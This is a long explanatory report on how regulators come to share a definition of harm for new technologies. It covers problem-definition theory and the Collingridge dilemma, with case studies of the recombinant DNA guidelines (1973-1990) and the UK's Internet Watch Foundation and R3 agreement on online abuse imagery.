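# How regulators reach a shared definition of harm for fast-moving technologies

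## What it means for regulators to agree on a problem

Regulators share a definition of harm when two or more public bodies with separate powers decide real cases by the same account of what the harm is, what causes it and who must act on it. The bodies may belong to one government, such as a health ministry and a transport ministry, or to several. Regulators mostly agree already on familiar harms. But they have to define the harms of a fast-moving technology while it is still changing, and they often disagree for years about what to count, what to prohibit and what companies must report. This difficulty arose with genetic engineering in the 1970s and again with internet content, synthetic biology, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence.

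Political scientists call such an account a problem definition. *The powers of problem definition* (Weiss, 1989) describes it as a package of ideas that includes the causes and consequences of an undesirable situation and a theory of how to improve it.

### Why the definition comes first

A harm can go on for decades without a definition, but nobody can enforce a rule against it until it is defined. Inspectors need to know what to look for, companies need to know what to report, and courts need to know what counts as a breach.

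The standard account of how a condition becomes a problem for government comes from a 1984 book on political agendas by John Kingdon, an American political scientist. Many bad conditions persist without anyone treating them as the government's business. They become problems, in words that Knaggård (2013) quotes from Kingdon in *Framing the Problem*, "when we come to believe that we should do something about them". Officials come to believe this because a number they routinely measure has moved (an indicator), because an accident or crisis has made the matter vivid (a focusing event), or because they have received reports on an existing programme (feedback). Even then, the government may not act. Kingdon described three separate streams, of problems, policy proposals and politics, running through the political system at the same time. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026)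 traces this idea to an older theory of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move independently and meet more or less by chance. A problem reaches the agenda when a "policy entrepreneur" joins it to a proposal at the right moment. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis point out in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that Kingdon designed the scheme for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. New technologies create many such situations.

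Knaggård criticizes Kingdon's account because problems in it seem to appear by themselves, when somebody has to interpret the number or the accident. Rising carbon dioxide and Hurricane Katrina become a climate problem for a legislature only when someone tells a story that connects them to human emissions, and in doing so narrows the range of remedies. In the Swedish climate debate between 1975 and 2007, scientists often told that story, above all the meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had close ties to the Social Democratic government and met with civil servants and politicians in official committees.

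Deborah Stone, another political scientist, called these "causal stories" in a 1989 article and sorted them into four kinds, which Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* lists as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. In an accidental story, nature or luck did the damage, as in a hurricane. In an intentional story, someone knowingly caused it, as when a company chooses profit over pollution control. In a mechanical story, someone acts through a machine or an obedient subordinate. In an inadvertent story, someone meant to do one thing and carelessly or unknowingly caused another. The choice of story matters to a regulator because an accident leaves nobody to regulate. Technology companies and their critics often accept the same facts but disagree about which kind of story the facts fit.

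Disagreement over how to define a problem can continue after a law passes. Rochefort and Cobb (1993), in *Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice*, find that problem definition plays a part in raising an issue, designing the programme and enacting the law, though they also thought the concept immature as a tool of analysis. Weiss shows its effect on the forms that the US federal government sends to citizens and firms. Under a 1942 statute, officials decided what they needed to know, and a form counted as an unreasonable burden if another agency already collected the same data. The budget office approved nearly every request for thirty years. After 1974, President Ford and a group of legislators promoted a different idea, that bureaucrats left to themselves ask for too much and that any information beyond what Congress required was an unreasonable burden. Congress wrote this into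 the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. Both sides agreed that there were a lot of forms, but they disagreed about why, and so about whom to restrain.

### The four parts of a definition

A definition that a regulator can apply to cases has four parts: the thing covered, the harm, the threshold (the size or kind of harm that triggers a rule), and who is responsible. Other writers divide definitions differently, but this division is convenient for comparing cases. It is useful because two agencies can agree on three parts, believe they agree on all four, and still reach different answers.

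In a hypothetical city, the transport agency licenses e-scooter hire companies and the product-safety agency oversees goods sold in shops. In one year, the city's hospitals treat 880 people for e-scooter injuries. Of these, 520 were using hired scooters (500 crashes and 20 battery burns) and 360 were using their own (300 crashes and 60 burns). Most go home the same day, but 60 users of hired scooters (50 crashes and 10 burns) and 70 users of private scooters (40 crashes and 30 burns) stay overnight.

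The transport agency counts injuries from crashes on hired scooters that lead to an overnight hospital stay. It reports 50 injuries and holds the hire company responsible. The product-safety agency counts any scooter injury that leads to a hospital visit. It reports 880 and holds the manufacturer responsible. The table starts from the transport agency's definition and changes one part at a time.

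| Part changed | Injuries counted | Rule the agency would reach for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Speed limiters on hire fleets |
| Thing covered: private scooters as well | 90 | A standard for scooters on sale in shops |
| Harm: battery burns as well | 60 | Fire tests for hire-fleet batteries |
| Threshold: any hospital visit | 500 | Helmets and rider training, to prevent minor falls |
| Who is responsible: the city's road department, for the 20 crashes that potholes caused | 20 | A schedule for road repairs |

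Both agencies have counted correctly, but a newspaper that compared their counts of 50 and 880 would probably report that one of them was hiding something. The largest single difference, a factor of ten, comes from the threshold, which is also the part a reader is least likely to notice. A hire company that answers to both agencies has to keep two sets of records.

The unit used to measure a problem affects how agencies behave as well as the totals they report. According to Weiss, President Ford ordered agencies in March 1976 to cut the number of their forms by a tenth before the end of June. They did, often by stapling several short forms into one long one. Ford then switched to counting hours and told them to cut the time people spent filling in forms by 7 million hours.

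Responsibility covers both the party that must prevent the harm and the regulator that must make sure it does. Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* uses the term "institutional uncertainty" for doubts about which regulatory body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to apply or update the law. In the invented city, both agencies could reasonably claim responsibility for the battery fires, or each could leave them to the other.

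### Too early, then too late

All four parts are harder to settle when a technology changes quickly. The pacing problem is the gap between a technology and its rules when the technology changes faster. Gary Marchant, the legal scholar most often associated with the idea, argues in "The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law" (2011) that technologies are accelerating while legislation, regulation and the courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others have no meaningful oversight. Andrew Askland gives privacy rules as an example in his introduction to the collection that contains the chapter, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Drafters write these rules for information technology as it exists at one moment, and the technology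 then changes.

A rule's description of the technology it covers is usually the first part to go out of date. *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) recounts that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no definition of general-purpose AI, because its drafters had in mind systems designed for specific purposes. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, and negotiators were still arguing over how to treat general-purpose models in the last weeks of talks in 2023.

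Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that the metaphor of a race between law and technology implies that the progress of each can be measured, when nobody has explained how. A regulator can be "behind" only on a particular question, such as whether an existing rule covers a new practice.

Regulators cannot fully solve the problem of slow regulation by starting sooner. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why in 1980, and his explanation is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, when a government could still steer it, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This happens because people build businesses and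 habits around the technology and then defend them. Americans, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began cleaning them up.

Genus and Stirling think people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. They have a point, since he also suggested that governments could get around the dilemma by keeping several technical options open, preferring reversible decisions, and favouring many small installations over a few enormous ones.

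The dilemma is also more severe for some harms than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the difference to whether the mechanism of harm is familiar. A factory may use a new process and still emit a pollutant that chemists understand well. Risks of this kind have been managed better, as have risks that arise in scientific research itself and in systems such as civil aviation, where engineers can build precaution into equipment and routine. Management has been worse where the mechanism is newly identified, where the risk depends on how people and governments respond to the innovation, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. If the same holds for definitions, regulators will probably agree quickly on harms they recognise from elsewhere and stall on harms that depend on human behaviour. The article draws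 mainly on environmental, health and safety risks, so the pattern may not extend to speech or finance.

One response to the dilemma is to stop expecting a final answer. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) starts from four features of emerging technologies: scarce information at the outset, repeated change, the possibility of extreme outcomes, and people who react to a rule by evading it or campaigning against it. It recommends adaptive regulation as the default, with regulators reviewing and updating their rules at intervals as they learn. Applied to harm, this means regulators adopt a working definition for immediate use and expect to revise it. Each revision can break the continuity of the data. If the invented city moves its threshold from overnight stays to any hospital visit, its injury figures rise tenfold in a year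 even though nothing has changed on the roads.

Statutes are poorly suited to definitions that need frequent revision, so much of the work happens in soft law, meaning guidance, codes and standards that shape conduct without being legally binding. Standard-setting bodies, which are usually international organisations, often write these rules and definitions for others to adopt. They typically cannot fine anyone, but their texts gain force when national regulators copy them into their own rules, or when officials and judges use them to interpret binding terms. Verfassungsblog notes this influence on interpretation for non-binding recommendations in EU law.

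In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that formal rulemaking in the United States now requires so much procedure that agencies avoid it and rely instead on soft law, such as guidance and informal enforcement, which reduces transparency and democratic accountability. Regulators may agree on a common definition quickly partly because few people had a chance to object to it.

### Whether the general law is enough

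Dickinson's larger complaint is that most new technology law is unnecessary. Legislators move from wonder to fear to lawmaking, a cycle Dickinson finds in the histories of the printing press, the elevator and ChatGPT. Members of the 118th US Congress alone proposed more than 150 bills on AI. Courts can already apply tort, contract and criminal law, which do not go out of date with particular technologies because they do not mention them. A legislature that acts early has to guess where the technology is going, and the companies with the most at stake will influence its guess. Existing law already covers most inventions. Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a high-technology device.

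Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* separates four kinds of legal problem that a new technology can cause. The technology may call for a special law to restrict or encourage it. It may leave people unsure how an existing rule applies. An existing rule may cover conduct it should leave alone, or miss conduct it should cover. Or the rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true. Most inventions, such as the electric can opener, cause none of these problems. Computers, however, left lawyers unsure whether stored data was "a writing" under old statutes that required one, and in vitro fertilisation produced an embryo outside the body, which was new to the law.

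Murder is an easy case because lawyers settled all four parts of the definition long ago. General law works well when all the parts are settled and badly when one is open, as it was with the computer data. It also works through individual lawsuits, after the event. A judge can decide whether a hire company owes money to a rider with a broken wrist, but the judgment will not settle how two agencies should count battery burns or bind a regulator in another country.

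The objection does affect what should count as success, because a shared definition need not be a new statute. If several regulators agree that an old word such as "fraud" covers a new practice, and then act on that reading, they have a shared definition, and probably a more durable one than a new category would be.

### Three dates

The sections that follow use three dates to measure how quickly regulators agreed. This measure is the report's own and is not established in the literature. The *first alarm* is when a public body, or experts addressing one, first said that the technology posed a harm needing action. The *first common text* is when several bodies first adopted or published the same definition. The *first common use* is when several bodies first applied that definition to real cases.

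Suppose surgeons in the invented city wrote to the health ministry about e-scooters in March 2019, the two agencies published a joint definition in September 2021, and both first used it to compile their figures in January 2023. The agencies would have had a shared definition 30 months after the surgeons wrote, but would not both have used it until 46 months after.

Choosing a start date takes judgement. If a coroner had made a pointed remark about scooters in June 2018, one historian would count from that date and add nine months to both figures, while another would say that a remark about a single death does not count as an alarm. Differences of a few months between cases therefore mean very little, but differences of many years can mean something. The yardstick also measures only speed. Regulators can agree quickly on a bad definition, and Dickinson would say that they often do.

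Agreeing on the wording of a definition is weaker than applying it in the same way. Weiss observes that officials can act without agreeing on the problem, and that rival definitions "may survive to haunt the implementation process", because the people who carry out a policy bring their own ideas of what it is for. A coalition can agree on common language long enough to pass a measure and then break up. Two agencies may sign the same sentence about "serious injury" and still count different patients. A case therefore counts here as unfinished if regulators share a text but apply it differently.

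The cases are five fast-moving technologies between 1973 and December 2026. In most of them, regulators agreed fairly quickly on a definition of one harm but stalled on another, which allows a comparison within the same technology. The cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often regulators succeed in general.

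## Genetic engineering, 1973 to 1990

Genetic engineering is the earliest of the five cases, and the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from two different organisms with enzymes, join the pieces in a test tube and put the result into a bacterium, which copied the foreign genes every time it divided. They called the joined molecule recombinant DNA. The main US research agencies had a common definition of its laboratory hazards within about three and a half years. In 1990 the United States and Europe still disagreed about how to judge engineered organisms proposed for release into a field.

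### From the first alarm to the guidelines

Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), traces the earliest doubts to a private telephone call in June 1971 (*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, had heard that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack objected that the virus also makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and that the bacterium involved, *Escherichia coli*, lives in the human gut. Counting from this call would add two years to the intervals below.

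Scientists raised the alarm publicly at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, held in New Hampshire from 11 to 15 June 1973. Most participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, warned the academy that scientists would eventually be able to create viruses with unpredictable properties and that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked it to set up a committee.

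Ten months later, in April 1974, Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to draft a reply, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Their open letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone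 observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine.

NIH created its committee on 7 October 1974. The international meeting was held at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975, seven months after the letter. About 150 people came, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if laboratories took precautions proportionate to the risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and put off a few as too dangerous to attempt with existing equipment. They intended the statement as a working definition, calling the ratings "interim assignments" and expecting to raise or lower them with experience.

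NIH's committee met in San Francisco as soon as the conference ended, and the agency adopted the Asilomar recommendations as temporary rules. NIH took another sixteen months to write its own. It received many letters about an early draft, most complaining that it was too lax. In December 1975 the committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item, which Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, calls "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". Fredrickson, who had become NIH director that year, then insisted on a public hearing, which annoyed some scientists. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976, three years after the Gordon Conference. In its announcement, NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

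At this point only one agency had adopted the guidelines. On 22 September President Ford wrote about them to the heads of all federal departments (White House, *Memorandum for the Heads of Departments and Agencies*, 1976), and an interagency committee met soon afterwards. The research agencies agreed readily. According to Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977), by January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency had all said they would apply the guidelines to their grantees. The first common text therefore came 43 months, or slightly less, after the first alarm. Its first common use followed soon after, when these agencies began to award grants on the new terms.

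### Matching containment to risk

The guidelines settled all four parts of a definition. They covered DNA molecules that scientists had joined outside a living cell and that could copy themselves inside one. The harm was infection or ecological damage by an escaped organism. The threshold varied with the type of experiment, and experiments that seemed more dangerous required more laboratory barriers. Responsibility fell first on the scientist in charge, then the university or institute, and then NIH.

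Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good laboratory practice. P2 added limited access and safety cabinets for work that sprayed droplets into the air. P3 required controlled entry, air that flowed inwards and cabinets for all open work. P4 required a sealed building or suite with airlocks, showers and treated waste, like those already used for the most dangerous natural germs.

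Biological containment, which relied on weakened organisms, had three levels. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K12, which does not normally settle in the human gut. EK2 required scientists to disable the bacterium or the DNA carrier until the inserted genes had less than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals. Every experiment needed both a physical and a biological containment level, so that one barrier could hold if the other failed.

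NIH banned some experiments at any level of containment. Scientists could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, clone genes for the most potent toxins, make plant diseases more virulent, or give microbes a drug resistance that might make a treatment less effective. They could not deliberately release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. They needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product.

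Take a laboratory in 1977 that is looking for a particular chicken gene. The scientists plan to chop up all of a chicken's DNA and put random fragments into *E. coli*, which biologists called a shotgun experiment. They first check the prohibited list. Chicken DNA is not on it, they will grow only small cultures, and nothing will leave the building. Next they look up the source of the DNA. Birds require P3 and EK2, so they need a controlled laboratory and one of the few weakened strains that NIH has certified. The levels change if they change the experiment, as the rules that Singer sets out show:

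| DNA put into *E. coli* | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Chicken, random fragments | P3 with EK2 |
| Chicken, one fragment at least 99% pure and free of harmful genes | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| Chicken, a copied fragment already fully studied and shown to be harmless | P2 with EK1 |
| Frog that makes no potent toxin, random fragments | P2 with EK2 |
| Monkey, random fragments from adult tissue | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |

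The committee ranked random DNA fragments as riskier than purified ones because nobody knew what the random fragments contained. It ranked monkey DNA above chicken DNA, and chicken DNA above frog DNA, because it thought DNA from animals closer to humans was more likely to carry a virus or gene that could hurt people. In early 1977 NIH had not certified any EK3 system, so experiments with monkey DNA could be done only in the few P4 laboratories.

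Scientists estimated the hazard of their own work in the grant application. A biohazard committee at their institution certified the facilities, and NIH's reviewers made a separate judgement. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives loss of funding as the penalty for breaking the rules. NIH therefore needed no new law to make most American researchers comply.

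The levels were informed guesses. NIH acknowledged that there was no known case of recombinant DNA producing a hazardous organism. But microbiologists had decades of practice in containing dangerous germs, and the four physical levels roughly followed those that the federal Center for Disease Control recommended for known infections. This fits the pattern suggested earlier, that regulators agree sooner on harms whose mechanism they recognise.

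Britain wrote its own guidelines in 1976. Singer found them similar in substance to the American ones but hard to compare, because the two countries defined the containment categories differently. The British guidelines were stricter at the lower levels and the American ones at the highest, and Britain did not prohibit any experiment outright.

### The trouble with revising it

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who would have told them how unlikely K12 was to become an epidemic germ. NIH had promised to review the text at least once a year but had set no procedure for changing it.

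The revision took until 2 January 1979, thirty months after the original guidelines and almost as long as it had taken to get from the Gordon Conference to those guidelines. By then far more people had a stake. Cambridge (Massachusetts), Ann Arbor and other places held their own hearings. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none became law. Friends of the Earth sued to stop all the work, and another plaintiff tried to stop an NIH safety experiment. NIH held two more hearings and answered 170 letters. The new version exempted many experiments, lowered the containment for others and, at last, included a way to keep changing the rules. The government also gave more seats on the advisory committee to people who were not scientists.

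The episode suggests that correcting a quick working definition later is not simple. Many more outsiders were watching when NIH revised its definition than when it wrote the first version. NIH would have saved time by including a procedure for revision in the original text.

### What the scientists left out

The guidelines were about laboratory accidents, and Asilomar's organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that many attendees were worried about weapons, but that the organisers feared an alarmist reaction and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered them. In July 1975, about four months after the meeting, the general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency confirmed to David Baltimore, one of the organisers, that the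 convention banned the use of recombinant DNA to make weapons. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, went on to run a large secret programme that included genetic engineering.

The 1976 guidelines also left out ethics and dealt only with safety, although NIH recognised in its environmental statement that scientists might one day alter human heredity and called for broad public discussion. The guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, so a drug company using its own money could ignore them (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The federal interagency committee concluded in 1977 that only a new statute could cover private laboratories. When Congress failed to pass one, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use the powers they already had.

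Historians have objected to this narrowness. Sheldon Krimsky argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the scientists had defined the problem so that only people who stood to gain from the technique had the expertise to judge it. Wright's *Molecular Politics*, which compares American and British policy, similarly argues that once Asilomar had treated the issues as technical, biomedical researchers naturally ended up at the centre of the decisions. Wright belongs to the campaign group Biosafety Now, whose post *Spineless Again* includes an email in which Wright goes further and says that the organisers had to exclude "the most fundamental questions about future military, industrial, and medical applications" because the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary controls under NIH. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is this habit of scientific self-regulation,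 which people still hold up as a model.

Berg later defended the meeting, writing that other uses of the technology lay far in the future and that participants had to deal first with the danger scientists had themselves raised. Fredrickson insisted that "the beginnings were honorable", since the researchers had stopped valuable work over a risk that nobody had shown to exist. He could also point to the advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment whom NIH consulted in February 1976.

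That last point supports the critics more than NIH, because the outside advisers saw the guidelines after the scientists had drafted them, and Fredrickson himself described the changes that followed as mainly administrative. Britain, by contrast, gave trade union representatives of laboratory workers seats on its advisory group. Wright finds that British and American policy differed between 1976 and 1978, before concern about competitiveness brought them back together.

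On speed, however, the participants probably had the better of the argument. Four days were enough to agree on containment, and it is hard to believe that they would have been enough for weapons and human heredity as well. A fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 gives a hint of what a wider agenda does. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), it had five themes, one of which included biological weapons, and the people attending had such varied interests that it could not have held a single focused debate like the one in 1975. (The field is also vastly larger now, so the agenda cannot take all the blame.)

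### Product or process

Commercial release was the first omission to cause problems for regulators. The Asilomar statement had warned of serious problems if industry and agriculture used the technique on a large scale, and NIH responded in 1976 by banning release. The ban did not help regulators judge organisms designed to live outdoors.

One of the first was the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae*, which lives on leaves and makes a protein that helps ice form. The ice damages crops on cold nights. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for that protein and asked to spray the altered strain on potato plants. NIH, which by then allowed exceptions to its ban, approved the test in 1983. A federal judge blocked it the next year because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. The scientists sprayed their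 potatoes in April 1987, with a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

The agency was involved because the US government had decided to regulate engineered organisms according to their intended use. On 26 June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among existing agencies under existing laws, much as Califano had tried to do. The Food and Drug Administration took food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture took plant pests and animal vaccines, and EPA took pesticides and some other microbes. Officials reasoned that genetic engineering was not dangerous in itself, so regulators should ask the same questions about an engineered pesticide as about any other. This became known as the product approach.

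In the same summer the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members included the United States and most of western Europe, published *Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations*. Its government experts concluded that regulators could assess engineered organisms in much the same way as others, and that there was no scientific basis for special legislation. For organisms to be used outdoors, they recommended an independent review of each case before release, then a gradual move from the greenhouse to small plots and then large ones. Both sides could sign the text because Americans could cite the passage on legislation and Europeans the review before every release.

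The European Community instead chose the process approach, in which the method of making an organism decided whether the rules applied. Denmark had passed its own gene technology law in 1986, and the common market needed uniform rules. On 23 April 1990 the Community adopted two directives, one on the use of engineered microbes in laboratories and factories and one on deliberate release. The second covered any organism whose genetic material had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally". A company had to notify the authorities, assess the risk and obtain consent before releasing such an organism, whatever its intended use.

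The frost bacterium illustrates the difference. Suppose one scientist deletes the ice gene with recombinant DNA, and another destroys the same gene by treating bacteria with a chemical and picking out the mutants. The two strains might behave identically on a potato leaf. The European directive required consent for the first strain but not the second, because it exempted mutation by older methods. In the United States, both were pesticides if a farmer sprayed them to prevent frost damage, and EPA had authority over both.

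The American approach depended partly on how an organism was made. Under the Coordinated Framework, a microbe counted as new if scientists had combined genes from different genera to make it. The Department of Agriculture's 1987 rules applied to plants that scientists had engineered with DNA from a plant pest.

Supporters of the product approach argue that the method used to make an organism is a poor guide to its danger, so a rule based on method burdens harmless organisms and misses risky ones produced by conventional breeding. Supporters of the process approach reply that engineers can make combinations nobody has experience with, and that regulators need to know whether a rule applies before anyone has measured the risk. Both arguments are sound, but the first is about the harm and the second is about what the rule covers. Once an organism was under review, European assessors also asked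 whether it would spread, poison anything or pass on its genes.

The OECD's report gave governments their first common text on releasing engineered organisms, ten years after NIH's 1976 ban, which was arguably the first alarm about release. Governments on the two sides of the Atlantic applied the report so differently that by 1990 they still had no common way of using it. The European rules depended on a boundary between methods, which became harder to draw when engineers later learned to write DNA from scratch.

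## Internet content since 1995

In the mid-1990s millions of people began to publish text and pictures on the Internet, and governments had to decide what to object to. One concern was photographs of child sexual abuse, which official texts of the time call child pornography. (Many officials now avoid that term because it makes the crime sound milder than it is.) The other was material that adults could lawfully publish and read but that might harm some of the people who saw it, such as pornography within reach of children. The same officials often dealt with both in the same months. British authorities had a working arrangement for the abuse photographs about sixteen months after the alarm was raised, but governments still have no common definition of the lawful but harmful material.

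### The police letter and the R3 agreement

In July 1995 police in Europe, America, South Africa and the Far East arrested members of a ring that exchanged abuse images over the Internet. *The Regulation of Pornography and Child Pornography on the Internet* (Akdeniz, 1997) reports that the investigation, Operation Starburst, identified 37 men, nine of whom were arrested in Britain.

Much of this material travelled through Usenet, a collection of public discussion boards called newsgroups. Internet service providers stored copies of the newsgroups for their customers to read, so their computers held whatever strangers had posted. Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 made it an offence to distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child, but it was unclear whether a provider did so by carrying a newsgroup.

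On 2 August 1996 London's Metropolitan Police met Internet providers. Mike Hoskins, who ran the vice unit, told them that the police would intervene if the industry did not clean up the Internet. In mid-August the unit sent them a list of 133 newsgroups. According to The Independent, the accompanying letter warned that providers could be prosecuted if they did not block the pornographic material. UPI's *Britain urges Internet clean-up* (1996) quotes Ian Taylor, the science minister, as distinguishing illegal material, on which the police already acted, from "undesirable or distasteful material", which parents and schools could screen out with software.

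Most of the newsgroups on the police list carried abuse images, but Akdeniz found that it also included groups about tickling, wrestling and homosexuality, some of which might contain no pornography. The police had apparently seen illegal pictures in them because people often posted the same message to many groups at once. Akdeniz objected that the police were censoring lawful discussion without any debate in Parliament. Providers argued that the pictures would simply move to groups with innocent names, where children were more likely to find them. But few people disputed that the abuse images were illegal.

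The industry responded on 23 September with *R3 Safety-Net* (1996), a proposal by two trade bodies, the Internet Services Providers Association and the London Internet Exchange, and a new not-for-profit body, the Safety-Net Foundation. The three Rs were rating, reporting and responsibility. The Department of Trade and Industry had brought the providers together with the Home Office and the police, and all three public bodies endorsed the proposal the day it appeared.

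The proposal does not define child pornography. It states that whatever is illegal offline is also illegal online. Users would answer for what they posted, the police would enforce the law, and providers would remove illegal material once somebody had identified and verified it. The proposal calls lawful but offensive material "a quite separate issue", which customers could handle with filters.

Only one of the four parts of a definition, responsibility, was still unsettled. The 1978 Act covered photographs, and a single indecent photograph of a child was enough for an offence. In 1994 Parliament extended the Act to electronic data and to "pseudo-photographs", computer-made pictures that looked like photographs. The old wording might have been enough even without the amendment. Two men arrested before it took effect, over a large collection on a Birmingham University computer, argued that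 files on a disk were not photographs. The Court of Appeal rejected this in late September 1996, within days of the R3 announcement, ruling that the disk was "a copy of an indecent photograph". Computers had raised a similar doubt about whether stored data was "a writing". The judges resolved the doubt about photographs without a new statute.

The negotiators therefore needed a little over seven weeks. They were also negotiating under threat. The proposal says that an agreed standard of reasonable conduct could give providers a defence if prosecutors accused them of knowingly carrying illegal material. The threat was credible only because the offence was already settled, so it is hard to say how much each sped up the talks.

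### How the hotline judged a report

The Safety-Net Foundation renamed itself the Internet Watch Foundation and opened its hotline on 3 December 1996. Anyone could report a newsgroup message or web page by telephone, post, e-mail or fax. Staff put the complaint into a standard form and checked the material against a list of criteria. If it appeared to be illegal and came from Britain, the foundation would try to trace the author and ask them to remove it. If the author refused, the foundation would go to the provider and the police. If the material came from abroad, the foundation would pass the details to the foreign provider, if it could find one, and to the National Criminal Intelligence Service, which would contact police in the other country. Once the foundation had told British providers about an item, they could no longer claim that they did not know about it.

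A user might report a message with three files attached: a written story, a photograph of an adult, and a picture assembled on a computer to look like the abuse of a child. The story falls outside the 1978 Act, which covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs. The photograph of the adult also falls outside it, although the hotline also took reports of adult material that might be criminally obscene. The third file is within the Act because, since 1994, an image that "appears to be a photograph" has been enough. Staff have to predict what a court would say about each file under an existing offence, but they do not have to decide whether it is offensive or bad for society.

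Akdeniz doubted that the hotline would work, arguing that users would report whatever offended their own taste and that courts should decide what was illegal. The first results support the point about taste. Arthur (1997), in *Internet watchdog slow to sniff out porn*, reports that the hotline received 34 calls in its first full month and that only half concerned illegal material. About six went to the police, and none of the material came from Britain. But the staff's job was to sort the calls, and half is a reasonable proportion for a hotline that anyone can ring.

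A Home Office minister told Parliament that by 26 June 1997 the Internet Watch Foundation had received 94 reports covering 1,008 separate items (Hansard, 1997). Nine of those reports, covering 71 items, or about one item in fourteen, concerned material that someone in Britain had apparently posted. The foundation's *Our history* states that Britain hosted more than 18 per cent of the world's child sexual abuse imagery in 1996. Both figures could be right, because the minister counted by where the poster was and the foundation by where the files were stored. The foundation could count only material that it knew about, however, so "the world's" is probably too strong. The foundation now puts the British share below one per cent, and has assessed more than 3.6 million reports since it began.

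### Complaints about the foundation

Some critics thought the foundation did too little. About two years after the hotline opened, Childnet International, a children's charity whose director sat on the foundation's policy board, wrote in its *Review of the Internet Watch Foundation* that the government had misunderstood its own scheme. Officials wrote as if all providers had signed a code that obliged them to remove whatever the foundation identified, but one trade body was still adding that rule to its code, the other had only statements of best practice with no penalties, and some providers belonged to neither. The foundation had two boards, each able to veto the other, and the police had no formal system for telling the foundation what became of its reports.

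Childnet also wanted the foundation to assess whole newsgroups. At the time, staff would examine one message and recommend its removal while similar or worse ones stayed up in the same group. Childnet compared this to bailing out a bath with the tap running. Providers replied that blocking whole groups would drive the material elsewhere. Childnet accepted that its method would sometimes block a lawful message, but thought the benefits outweighed this.

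Wrongful blocking became a larger issue after 2004, when the foundation began giving providers a list of web pages hosted abroad to block for British customers. In December 2008 it listed a Wikipedia article about a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions, because it judged the original cover potentially illegal. Several large providers blocked the page. Their filters also sent Wikipedia traffic through a few shared addresses, so Wikipedia could not tell customers apart, and many people in Britain temporarily could not edit any article anonymously.

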